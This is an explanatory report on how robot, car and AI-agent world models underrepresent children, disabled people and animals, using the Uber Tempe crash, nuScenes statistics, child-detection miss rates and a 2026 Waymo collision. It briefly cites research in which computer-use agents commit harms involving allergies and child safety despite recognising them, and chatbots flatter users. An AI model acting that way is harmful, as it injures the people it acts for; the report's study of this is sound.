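# Children, Disabled People and Animals in the World Models of Robots and AI Agents

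## What is a robot's world model, and who is missing from it?

A world model is a machine's internal representation of what is around it, what will happen next and what its own actions will cause. Self-driving cars and delivery robots need one to get down a street. Recommender systems (software that picks the next video or product to show) and AI agents (language models that carry out tasks on a computer) also need one, though theirs describes people and accounts more than roads. The machine can act only on what is in its model, so if a person is missing from the model, the machine acts as though that person were not there.

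Children, disabled people and animals are easy to leave out of a world model because they are rare in the recordings these systems learn from, and they look and move differently from the typical adult. Mistakes also often hurt them more. In this report, a vulnerable party is a person or animal likely to suffer more from a system's mistake, or less able to avoid, report or contest it. A poorly modelled party is one that the system often fails to detect, misclassifies or predicts wrongly.

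Researchers do not all mean the same thing by "world model". The driving paper *UniDrive-WM* (2026) gives the common description: understanding the current state and predicting the future one. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, want something narrower, a forecast of how the scene will change depending on what the robot does. In simplified notation, their definition is

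$$P(\text{future states} \mid s, a, g)$$

Here $s$ is the current state of the scene, $a$ is the sequence of actions the robot might take next, and $g$ is its instruction. The expression gives the probability of each possible future. Every forecast starts from $s$, so a child missing from $s$ is missing from every forecast, however good the forecasting. Hou and colleagues add that people also use "world model" for predictive structure inside large networks that have no separate component for prediction.

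### One street, stage by stage

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of self-driving software, describes the traditional design as a chain of four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control. The perception module detects, classifies and tracks objects and predicts their motion, in order to answer the question "Where is what, going where?"

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how the chain works. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's own driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The software is long out of date, but few other crashes have such a clear public record of what each stage produced, because the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a log of the ten seconds before impact.

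Sensing comes first. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings. If a parked van hides a pedestrian or glare washes her out, the later stages have no data about her. In Tempe, the system reported no sensor faults.

Detection means recognising from sensor data that something is there. A detector's miss rate is the share of people or objects present that it fails to find. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, it does not slow down for them. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. At 44 mph, and within the braking limits Uber had set, the car needed a little over 40 metres to stop, so it had enough room.

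Classification gives each detected object a label, and a wrong label leads to wrong assumptions, for instance that a person will move like a car. The Tempe system first labelled Herzberg a vehicle, then "other" (its word for an unknown object), and switched between the two several times. It then labelled her a bicycle, "other", and a bicycle again, but never a pedestrian.

Tracking links successive detections of an object so that the system can estimate the object's speed and direction. When tracking fails, the system treats a pedestrian halfway across the road as something that has just appeared. Uber's design made this failure likely because it discarded an object's history each time the object's label changed.

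Prediction forecasts where the object will go, and if the forecast is wrong, the car plans around the wrong place. Uber's software assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it, and that objects classified as "other" would stand still. As its classification of Herzberg changed, the software alternated between predicting that she would stay still and that she would move along the next lane, and neither prediction put her in the car's path. It could in principle have used her observed speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

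The planner comes last. It uses the world model to choose an action, which control then carries out. Even when every earlier stage is right about a pedestrian, the planner can brake too late or too gently. In Tempe, it received a correct forecast only 1.2 seconds before impact. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared false alarms. By then the software could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so the car began to slow gradually and hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

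Many machines have a fail-safe state, usually a full stop, for when they are uncertain or faulty. In an emergency this car relied instead on a human operator, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and also faults Uber's safety culture, so the world model was not solely to blame. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when a crash is certain. The company told investigators that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, Fortune (2019) reported. This is Uber's own estimate for a crash it had already studied, but it is consistent with the log.

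The log also supports a general warning from Stratil and colleagues that detection errors carry through into tracking and prediction. Herzberg was an adult, the kind of pedestrian such systems recognize best, but the bicycle at her side was enough to make her label unstable, and this led to errors two stages later, in prediction.

### When one network learns the whole chain

Newer systems learn some or all of these stages together. An end-to-end system maps sensor data straight to a driving path, with no hand-built boundary between detecting a person and steering around her. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo's approach is closer to Tesla's than many people suppose.

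Joint learning could well help a person like Herzberg. Useful information gets lost at the boundaries between modules, and a network that learns the stages together has no rule that discards an object's history when its label changes. But a pure end-to-end system produces no explicit list of objects, so after a crash, investigators may be unable to tell whether the network failed to detect the child or predicted that she would stop.

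Waymo has tried to keep both advantages. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single large model, trained end to end, that also outputs explicit objects and their attributes. A separate layer on the car then checks each path the model proposes. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, warned that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, but Stratil and colleagues, who do not, also report that end-to-end systems are hard to verify. Such a check can protect only the people whom the checking layer represents.

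### Models of users, and of people who are not users

A recommender system mostly models its user. Google Research's *USER-LLM*, for example, compresses a person's history of interactions into a small set of numbers and uses them to adapt a language model's output. Nothing in those numbers has to indicate that the user is nine years old. If a child borrows a parent's account, the numbers blend the two people's histories.

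For chatbots it is harder to say what the model of the user contains. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, report that several chatbots have an interpretable "user model", in the form of directions in their internal activity that correspond to inferences about the user. Researchers usually look for such directions with a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from the network's internal activity. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows that a high probe score is weaker evidence than it seems. Garg compared published probe scores for users' age, gender, education and social status with those of a simple classifier trained only on the wording of the same conversations. The text classifier reached 98% accuracy for age, the same as the best published probe, and 97% for education, compared with the probe's 96%. The probes may therefore have picked up little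 more than information already present in the text.

Language models role-played those conversations, which perhaps made the user's age unusually obvious. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested whether models could infer users' attributes from conversation history and found much weaker results. On most attributes, the model Kimi did no better than always guessing the most common group.

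There is stronger evidence that chatbots act on assumptions about what the user wants. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) prompted models to state their assumptions about people asking for personal advice, and the most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation". The researchers then found matching directions inside the models, and adjusting them made the models flatter users less. This tests whether those directions affect behavior, which a probe score alone does not. But the study concerns what people want, and it doesn't show whether a chatbot registers that it is talking to a child.

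A chatbot also models people who never write to it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compares a language model to an author who must work out the beliefs and intentions of the characters in a story. When someone asks a chatbot how to get a toddler to sleep, the answer depends on a picture of the toddler that the chatbot forms from that person's sentence or two, and the toddler cannot correct it. Such cases are common enough to have their own literature, which *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews.

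### Vulnerable is not the same as rare

Vulnerability has three parts: the chance of exposure to the machine, the severity of the harm if it errs, and the ability to avoid that harm or complain about it. A toddler playing in a driveway is vulnerable in all three ways. The definition includes complaint because developers learn about harm through complaints. A passenger can leave a one-star rating after a rough ride, but developers will learn about a dog's crushed paw only if someone sees it happen and reports it.

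Risk depends as much on the machine as on the person or animal that encounters it. A delivery robot that warns people only by beeping is a real risk to a deaf adult, while a chatbot that communicates in text poses no special risk to them.

How rare a category is in the data is separate from how vulnerable its members are. In *nuScenes* (2020), a widely used set of driving recordings, the least common of 23 labelled categories is the ambulance. Ambulances are heavy and loud and have trained drivers, so a car that models them badly puts the crew at little risk, though it could harm a patient by holding up the ambulance. Adult pedestrians account for 208,240 labels, nearly 18% of the total, according to *data card nuScenes*, but they have almost no protection from a moving car.

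The troubling cases are the people and animals that are vulnerable and rare in the data. The same count gives 2,066 labels for children, 1,072 for pushchairs, 787 for animals, 503 for wheelchairs and 395 for small personal vehicles such as scooters. Together they make up about one label for every 43 adult labels. These cases belong to the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together common, and a car that drives for long enough will meet all of them.

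Average scores hide such groups, so researchers also look at worst-group performance, a system's result on the group it serves worst. One early detector in the *nuScenes* tests had an average precision (a score that rewards finding real objects and penalises false alarms) of 30.5 out of 100 across ten categories, but it scored 68.4 on cars and 1.1 on bicycles. The bicycle score was low partly because many of the bicycles were parked away from the road. It rose to about 30 when the researchers counted only those on roads and pavements.

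### Four ways to fail someone

A system can fail a party in four different ways, and each calls for a different repair.

A person or animal can be missing from a robot's world model because the robot doesn't detect them. For example, a car backing out of a drive at dusk might not detect a three-year-old crouching behind it over a toy. Better sensors or more training images of crouching children may help.

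A party can be missing from a robot's world model because the model has no category for it. For example, a delivery robot whose software has categories only for adults, vehicles and obstacles might classify a woman leaning on a wheeled walking frame as an obstacle and brush past her as it would a bin. The omission can begin when people choose which categories to use. For its detection contest, the *nuScenes* team dropped categories with fewer than 10,000 labels or merged them into others. It relabelled children as "pedestrian", and wheelchairs, pushchairs and animals as "void". One remedy is a cautious default, which means treating any unidentified party as vulnerable. Uber's rule was nearly the opposite, since it assumed that "other" objects would stand still.

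The party is predicted wrongly. The software finds a blind man at the kerb and correctly labels him a pedestrian. It forecasts that he will hold back when the car edges forward, because most pedestrians do. He cannot see the car edging forward, and he steps out. More examples of the label "pedestrian" would not fix this; the system needs examples of how blind people cross roads. (Why such examples are scarce, and why learning systems cope badly without them, is a question of its own.)

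A robot can model a person or animal correctly while its objective gives them no value. For example, a harvester detects a fawn lying in the barley and correctly predicts that it will not move. Its planner counts only fuel, time and damage to the machine. Hitting the fawn would not increase any of these, so the harvester drives on.

Fixing that last failure requires changing the safety specification, because the model was already right and more data would not help. The specification states, in writing or code, what a system must do or avoid and how to weigh bad outcomes. One contested proposal is to add a protective weight to it, a factor that makes harm to a given party count for more in training, testing or planning.

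Office software can fail people in the same way. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, with everyday hazards involving allergies, accessibility needs and child safety. An agent can recognise each hazard only by combining two harmless-looking facts from different screens, and no instruction warns it to do so. According to the paper's full title, the agents "Know the Harm Between Screens, and Commit It Anyway". If so, more knowledge would not have helped. But "know" may be too strong, because an agent might identify a hazard when asked about it and still not connect the two facts while filling in a form. In that case, its working model was incomplete and it failed to predict the harm.

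## Why do learning systems model rare groups badly?

To train most of these systems, a program compares the system's outputs with the right answers, turns each error into a number called a loss, and adjusts the system to lower the average loss. A group that appears in few of the training examples adds little to that average, even when the system makes large errors on it.

### The arithmetic of an average

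Training reduces the quantity

$$\bar{L} = \sum_g p_g L_g$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the examples and $L_g$ is the average loss on that group.

Take an invented case. A car's detector meets a million pedestrians. One in a hundred belongs to a rare group, and the detector misses 40% of that group and 5% of everyone else. If each miss counts as a loss of one, the average is

$$0.01 \times 40\% + 0.99 \times 5\% = 0.40\% + 4.95\% = 5.35\%$$

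The group's miss rate is eight times everyone else's, but its misses add less than half a percentage point to the average. Suppose the developers have time for one improvement. Halving the group's misses would lower the average by 0.2 points, while a barely noticeable cut in the majority's miss rate, from 5% to 4.75%, would lower it by about 0.25 points. Even a perfect detector for the rare group would lower the average by only 0.4 points, which the developers could match by reducing the majority's miss rate to 4.6%. The majority is also easier to study, because a team must record about 100,000 encounters to get 1,000 with the rare group. So a team that judges itself by the average will focus on the majority.

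This is reasonable if every miss is equally bad, as a plain average assumes. Over the million encounters, the improvement for the majority prevents 2,475 misses and the improvement for the rare group prevents 2,000. The improvement for the rare group prevents more harm only if a miss does about a quarter more harm to someone in that group, which seems very likely for small children or frail people.

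The average also depends on where the developers measured it. If the same car with the same software drove outside a school or hospital where the group made up 30% of encounters, its average miss rate would be 15.5%.

The shares also matter during training, because each group influences the network's internal settings in proportion to its share. A large network can often fit nearly all its training examples without sacrificing one group to another, but a network that has fitted a few hundred pushchairs may still fail to recognise a new one. In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) retrained established detectors on 18 *nuScenes* categories instead of the ten used in the usual contest. A later version of the paper included CCF, a detector from 2026. Although the training set included the rare categories, CCF's average precision was 9.2 out of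 100 on categories with fewer than 5,000 labels, compared with 79.8 on those with more than 50,000.

Rarity also affects how a detector should label an ambiguous shape. *nuScenes* has about 101 adult labels for every child label. Suppose a child is 20 times as likely as an adult to produce a particular blurred shape. The odds are still about five to one that the shape is an adult, so a detector that minimises errors will label it an adult. Ma and colleagues found that detectors most often confused rare categories with the most common category of the same kind, which for pedestrians is adults. Some of this confusion may be an artefact, because they matched boxes up to two metres apart and adults often stand next to children.

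Recording ten times as much ordinary driving would help with only one of these problems. The training data would include ten times as many children, and therefore a wider range of them, but also ten times as many adults, so the children's share of the average would not change.

### Labels decide whom anyone can count

A developer can calculate a group's loss only if the data identifies the group. The *nuScenes* contest merges children into "pedestrian" and leaves out wheelchairs, pushchairs and animals. Children make up 0.9% of the about 220,000 labels in the merged category, according to the counts in the data card *NuScenes Dataset*. A detector could miss every child in the collection and still find 99% of the "pedestrians". In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) object that adults dominate the contest's pedestrian score, which hides how hard children are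 to detect.

The label counts overstate how many individuals from rare groups appear in the data. *nuScenes* consists of 20-second clips, and annotators labelled two frames per second, so one person who stays in view can produce about 40 labels. The 503 wheelchair labels could therefore come from as few as 13 wheelchairs. The real number is probably higher, because few people stay in view for a whole clip, but it is far below 503.

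Other datasets have fewer labels for rare groups. Ma and colleagues could not use the well-known KITTI and Waymo datasets because these label only three common categories. The training part of FLIR ADAS, a collection of thermal images, has 50,478 labels for people, 15 for pushchairs and 12 for animals (four dogs and eight deer). *LYNRED Mobility Dataset* (Arbez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer thermal collection with fewer categories, chosen to reduce this imbalance. The collection has a category for people but none for children, wheelchairs or pushchairs. This choice is understandable, since 15 pushchairs are too few to train or test a detector properly. But the results then no longer show the imbalance, which still exists on the street.

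Researchers then work on the categories that the contests score. *Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that earlier methods intentionally ignored uncommon categories because it is harder to get good results with less data. Results are often poor when researchers do score many categories. In *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023), a standard detector scored under 10% average precision on nearly half the categories tested, though the test covered distances of up to 250 metres, which makes detection harder for any category.

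Merging children and adults into one category can help a detector recognize children, because it can apply what it learns about heads and legs from 208,240 adult labels. A car that mistakes a child for an adult will still avoid hitting her, but its software has to predict what she will do without the information that she is a child. Developers can keep both the broad and narrow categories, because a detector can learn several labels for the same object. Ma and colleagues trained theirs to output "child", "pedestrian" and "object" together.

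If a dataset puts children and adults in one category, more recordings will not separate them. Somebody has to relabel the data or keep the finer labels from the start. *nuScenes* kept them, even though its contest does not use them, and *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) points out that the dataset's broad set of categories lets researchers focus on rare ones. Calculating most of the figures above required those finer labels.

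### Unusual people can look like errors

Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, describes a friend named Adam who has cerebral palsy and gets around the city by pushing his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He moves faster than most pedestrians, looks over his shoulder, and does not travel in a straight line. Strangers sometimes assume he is in trouble and push him back onto the pavement.

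Engineers usually clean data before training on it, often by discarding values far from the rest to remove sensor faults and labelling mistakes. But a sensor fault might also produce a track that moves quickly, faces the wrong way and weaves, so a rule that deletes faults could delete Adam's track too. Treviranus argued that machine learning treats disabled people's differences largely as outlying data to eliminate. Treviranus predicted this from how the methods work and did not test any vehicle.

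Some published filters remove labels for small or half-hidden people. Arbez and colleagues removed every label less than 10 pixels tall. For one of the original *nuScenes* detectors, researchers dropped objects that were less than 40% visible. Children are shorter than adults and more easily hidden by parked cars, so these rules probably remove a larger share of children than of adults. Unless the training code ignores the area where a label was removed, it treats the unlabelled child as background and penalises the detector for finding her.

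Filtering can continue once the car is on the road. Ma and colleagues built a system that combines a camera with lidar and discards any camera detection that the lidar cannot match, treating it as a false alarm. Their examples of failure include heavily hidden cars that the camera detector found and the combined system discarded, and the same rule would discard a half-hidden child if the lidar had no matching detection.

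A larger dataset does not fix this by itself, because a filter that removes one child in five will still remove one in five when the dataset is ten times the size.

### Small bodies leave less to see

Some of the difficulty is optical. Arbez and colleagues calculated how tall a pedestrian appears in their thermal images, using

$$h = \frac{f \times H \times h_{\text{image}}}{D \times H_{\text{sensor}}}$$

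Here $h$ is the person's height in pixels, $f$ is the focal length of the lens, $H$ is the person's real height and $D$ is the distance. The other two terms are the height of the image in pixels and the physical height of the sensor. At 50 metres, an adult 1.75 metres tall appears 28.8 pixels tall on one of their cameras and 40.8 on another with a narrower view. A child one metre tall appears 16.5 pixels tall on the first camera and 23.3 on the second. If the child has roughly an adult's proportions, she covers about a third as many pixels as the adult.

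By the formula, a one-metre child 29 metres from the car appears as tall as an adult 50 metres away. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the 21-metre difference in about a second and a half. On the camera with the wider view, the child falls below the 10-pixel minimum for labels at 82 metres, and the adult at 144 metres.

More training images can teach a detector to make better use of 16 pixels, but they can't add pixels as better sensors can. The narrower view gives about 40% more pixels in height, but it shows less of the roadside, where a child may be about to step out.

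Lidar has a similar limit because a small body reflects few laser pulses. Peri and colleagues found the lidar data too sparse for even humans to recognise pushchairs. Ma and colleagues' best system, which adds a camera, scored 37.0 for children within 30 metres and 1.5 beyond that, while its score for adults fell only from 90.2 to 63.9. Size cannot fully explain the drop, because the score for pushchairs only fell from 42.0 to 40.5. With so few examples, some of these differences may be due to chance. (A later section reports how often detectors miss children outright.)

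### Predictors learn how adults walk

Once a car has detected someone, it must predict where they will go, and averaging can make this prediction wrong for rare groups too. Moving pedestrians in *nuScenes* travel at 1.3 metres per second on average. Suppose that 99 of every 100 pedestrians at a certain kind of kerb walk at that speed and the hundredth is a child who runs at 3 metres per second. If the predictor cannot tell them apart and must give a single speed, it minimises its average squared error by predicting 1.317 metres per second. It therefore predicts that everyone will move about 2.6 metres in two seconds, but the child will run 6 metres, which is more than the width of a lane.

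The opposite error affects slow walkers. At a typical 1.3 metres per second, a person crosses a lane 3.5 metres wide in 2.7 seconds. Someone who walks at 0.6 metres per second needs almost 6 seconds, so a car that assumes the typical speed will predict an empty lane while she is still in it.

Many predictors avoid the single average by producing several possible paths, each with a probability. This is better, but the running child's path gets a probability of about 1%. A planner that braked for every path with a 1% probability would hardly move in a busy street, so developers have a reason to make it ignore such unlikely paths.

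More data could fix much of this, provided that the predictor receives something that distinguishes the child from the adults, such as a label. Sharma, Hade and Tian (2024), in *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, want detectors to report a pedestrian's type of vulnerability because it helps predict what the person will do. A network that works directly from images may pick up height and gait without a label. But if the predictor receives only the word "pedestrian" and a position, more examples will only refine an average over children and adults that predicts children badly.

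### The missing category in Tempe

The Uber crash described in the previous section shows how a missing category affects a system's moment-to-moment predictions. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and from a goal based on its label, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Pedestrians could have a goal only if they were near a crosswalk because, as the NTSB found, the design did not account for jaywalking.

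The software's record of Elaine Herzberg ran as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
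| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

Each new label erased the object's history, so the prediction kept resetting. That left the software with a single position, which is not enough to estimate a speed, so it usually predicted that the object would stay still. If the label lasted until the next observation, the software had enough history to predict movement. But it also used the goal it assigned to vehicles or bicycles, so it predicted movement along the lane, when Herzberg was walking across it.

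At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around what it took to be a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far for that plan to work. The software now identified her as a bicycle in the car's lane. Its forecast finally put her in the car's path, but it wrongly predicted that the bicycle would travel along the lane.

The software had a label for pedestrians but no description of a person walking a bicycle across the middle of a road. Each available label matched part of the sensor data but came with a wrong assumption about how the person would move. The same problem could occur with a child on a scooter, or with Adam in his wheelchair, in any system that has a short list of labels and a fixed behavior for each.

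### How the errors stay hidden

Developers do much of their testing in simulation, and a simulator can contain only the behavior that people put into it. If its pedestrians imitate recorded ones, rare movements will be as rare in the simulator as in the recordings, and even a billion simulated miles will mostly test a self-driving car against adults like those recorded. Developers can add unusual cases by hand, but only the ones they think of.

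Hand-built simulations also depend on assumptions. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was off while Uber's software drove, would have handled the same scene. Volvo ran 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, in which the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. In every simulated variation, Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. That was probably a fair assumption for her, but it would be a poor one for a child who stops halfway and runs back.

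Complaints could reveal what simulations leave out, but they come mostly from people who can easily make them. In Uber's test cars, the person behind the wheel could tap a tablet to tag an odd manoeuvre for the engineers, but a pedestrian who had to jump back could not. Adam's cerebral palsy also affects his speech, so a telephone line with voice recognition might not understand him.

In 10,000 encounters, the invented detector misses 40 people from the rare group and 495 from the majority. If half of the missed people in the majority complain but only one in twenty in the rare group do, the company receives about 248 complaints from the majority and two from the rare group. The rare group accounts for 7.5% of the misses but less than 1% of the complaints. A company that uses complaints to decide what to record next would collect still more data about the majority. More complaints of the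 same kind would not correct this, so someone has to look for the people who don't complain.

### How much would more data cure?

Sharma and colleagues think that bias against vulnerable pedestrians comes more from training data than from the design of detectors, and one of their results supports this. They trained five detectors on 2,000 images they had collected, mostly from the internet, in which 942 of the 5,932 labelled people had a visible disability. All five detectors scored higher on disabled people than on any other group, including people with no particular vulnerability. The researchers attribute this to the regular, recognisable shapes of wheelchairs and walking canes. If they are right, wheelchair users are not inherently hard to detect, and part of the problem with driving data is that it includes so few of them.

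The test was small, with only 196 images, and easy in some respects, because the researchers left people unlabelled if they were too small to identify. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well a system would detect a wheelchair 60 metres away. Data also helped less with recognising older people, whose average score was 0.41, compared with 0.53 for children. One of the researchers had judged by eye who looked 50 or over, and adding thousands of labels based on the same guess would not make the boundary clearer.

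Ma and colleagues provide evidence that design matters at least as much. They started with a lidar detector that scored 4.3 on rare categories. Adding a camera detector raised the score to 16.9, and training that camera detector on outside images raised it to 23.5. So the second kind of sensor gained 12.6 points and the extra data 6.6, although the split might have differed had they made the changes in another order. (A later section looks at such remedies in detail.)

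Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so a shortage of recordings was not the main problem. Its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained them to expect this, but did not include it among the goals its software could predict for pedestrians. More trips might have helped the software recognise a person pushing a bicycle, but would not have changed the rule that erased the pedestrian's tracking history.

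Uber later changed that rule. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when Uber reran the crash data, the revised software correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away. The software also had other changes, so the rerun does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping her history.

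## How well do self-driving cars handle children?

Companies that run driverless taxis rarely publish how often their software fails to detect a child, so the best-known figures come from research software. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight publicly available pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four driving datasets. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults, so they were nearly twice as likely to miss a child.

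### Eight detectors and 591 children

The datasets did not record anyone's age, so two annotators labelled the pedestrians in each image as children or adults, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, which left 19,524 adults and 591 children. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the dataset's box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

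| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster RCNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.82 |
| Cascade RCNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.44 |
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.83 |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 29.97 |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 12.95 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.68 |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 16.85 |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.56 |

Every detector did worse on children than on adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. With 591 children, chance could shift the average by perhaps four points either way, too little to explain a gap of twenty.

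The size of the gap between children and adults is a poor guide to which detector is best for a child. CSP has the smallest gap but misses half of the children, while Faster RCNN misses about a quarter, so a child would be safer in front of a car that used Faster RCNN. But the better detectors also have a greater relative difference between their miss rates for children and adults. Faster RCNN misses children at five times the rate of adults, compared with 1.3 times for CSP. Judging by these eight detectors, progress in detecting the average pedestrian helps children, but it helps adults much more.

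By day, the detectors missed 41.25% of children and 18.80% of adults. At night they missed 63.20% and 37.72%, so the gap between children and adults widened from 22.45 to 25.48 percentage points. The overall gap is smaller than either because about a quarter of the adults but only about an eighth of the children were in night images, which raised the adults' overall miss rate more. The rise in missed children at night is too large to be due to chance, but the three-point widening of the gap might well be, since only about 70 children appeared in the night images and the gap narrowed for three of the eight detectors.

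Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss so many children because children appear small in images. Children tended to have small bounding boxes, and so did the pedestrians whom the detectors missed. Size may well explain much of the gap between children and adults. But the researchers did not compare children with adults who appeared equally tall in the images, so their results cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of having few children in the training data. Developers need to know which is responsible because the two problems require different remedies.

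The researchers also checked whether the imbalance in their own test had distorted the result. They randomly discarded up to 80% of the adults and found nearly the same gap. This outcome was almost certain, because removing adults at random should barely change the adults' miss rate. The check doesn't show what would happen if a detector were trained on more children.

These numbers also don't measure the performance of the cars now carrying passengers. All eight detectors are old by current standards, although Li and colleagues note that Apollo, a self-driving system, has used detectors from the same family as YOLOX. Each detector also had only a single still image, whereas a car records many images per second. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 44% of children in each image would miss the same child in five consecutive images less than 2% of the time. The real rate is higher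 because a child who is small and badly lit in one image will be small and badly lit in the next, but the miss rate for a whole encounter must still be lower than the rate for one image. But the test was too easy in another respect, because it left out half-hidden children, who are the most likely to surprise a driver.

Robotaxis such as Waymo's also carry lidar, which does not depend on daylight. But when Ma and colleagues combined lidar with a camera, their system still scored far lower on children than on adults. A detector loses points for labelling a child as an adult, though a car that makes that mistake will still brake. The scores are therefore not miss rates, and they probably overstate the danger to children.

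The first version of the paper reported a detection gap of about 7.5 points between people with light and dark skin, and press articles still repeat that figure. The later version corrects the average gap to 0.44 points, with detectors missing people with light skin slightly more often. It still reports the age gap.

### The collision in Santa Monica

Much of the public evidence on self-driving cars in service comes from reports on single incidents. These reports can show which part of the system failed, but not how often such incidents happen. A later section covers fleet-wide crash statistics.

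At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the event from a school security camera and the car's own cameras. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left at a stop sign and drove north along 24th Street, past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last of the five by its right rear door, went round the front of it and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV that stood between her and the approaching car.

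The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. About 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, it had left a 15 mph zone. A car travelling at 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The car braked but hit the girl near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

The NTSB published this account on 3 March 2026 as preliminary, without a probable cause. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), an earlier document by the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, differs in one detail: it describes the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV, rather than a queue of vehicles. The NTSB's version is probably the better one, because the NTSB had video from two sources. The detail has some bearing on what a driver should have expected, because children get out of cars waiting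 in line outside a school at drop-off time.

Waymo contacted NHTSA on the day of the crash and published its own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, the company said that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

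If these figures are right, the car did much better than the modelled human. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph. The claim that the car detected the child almost instantly is also plausible, because it could hardly have slowed that much in so short a distance without braking early. But Waymo supplied these figures about its own crash. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said that the company had lately not had a great record of openness with its data.

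The comparison also seems to start the human driver at the same speed as the car, so it tests how well each reacts once the girl is visible, but not how fast each would have chosen to drive past the queue. A careful parent who knows the street might have been doing 10 mph. Plenty of other drivers would have been going faster than the Waymo car, and Riggs pointed out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people. It is therefore unclear whether a comparison that included the choice of speed would favor the car or the human driver.

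### What two miles an hour would have changed

The published speeds are enough for a rough calculation of what would have happened had the car still been doing 15 mph. For a car that brakes steadily,

$$v_0^2 - v_1^2 = 2ad$$

where $v_0$ is the speed when braking begins, $v_1$ is the speed at contact, $a$ is the deceleration and $d$ is the distance over which the car brakes. In Santa Monica the left-hand side was

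$$17^2 - 6^2 = 289 - 36 = 253$$

in miles per hour squared. Stopping from 15 mph requires only $15^2 = 225$. The same braking over the same distance would therefore have stopped the car before it reached the girl. Any speed below about 15.9 mph would have been low enough.

If the car braked at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, it braked for about 3.6 metres before contact. Braking equally hard from 15 mph, it would have stopped in 3.2 metres, only about 40 centimetres short of her.

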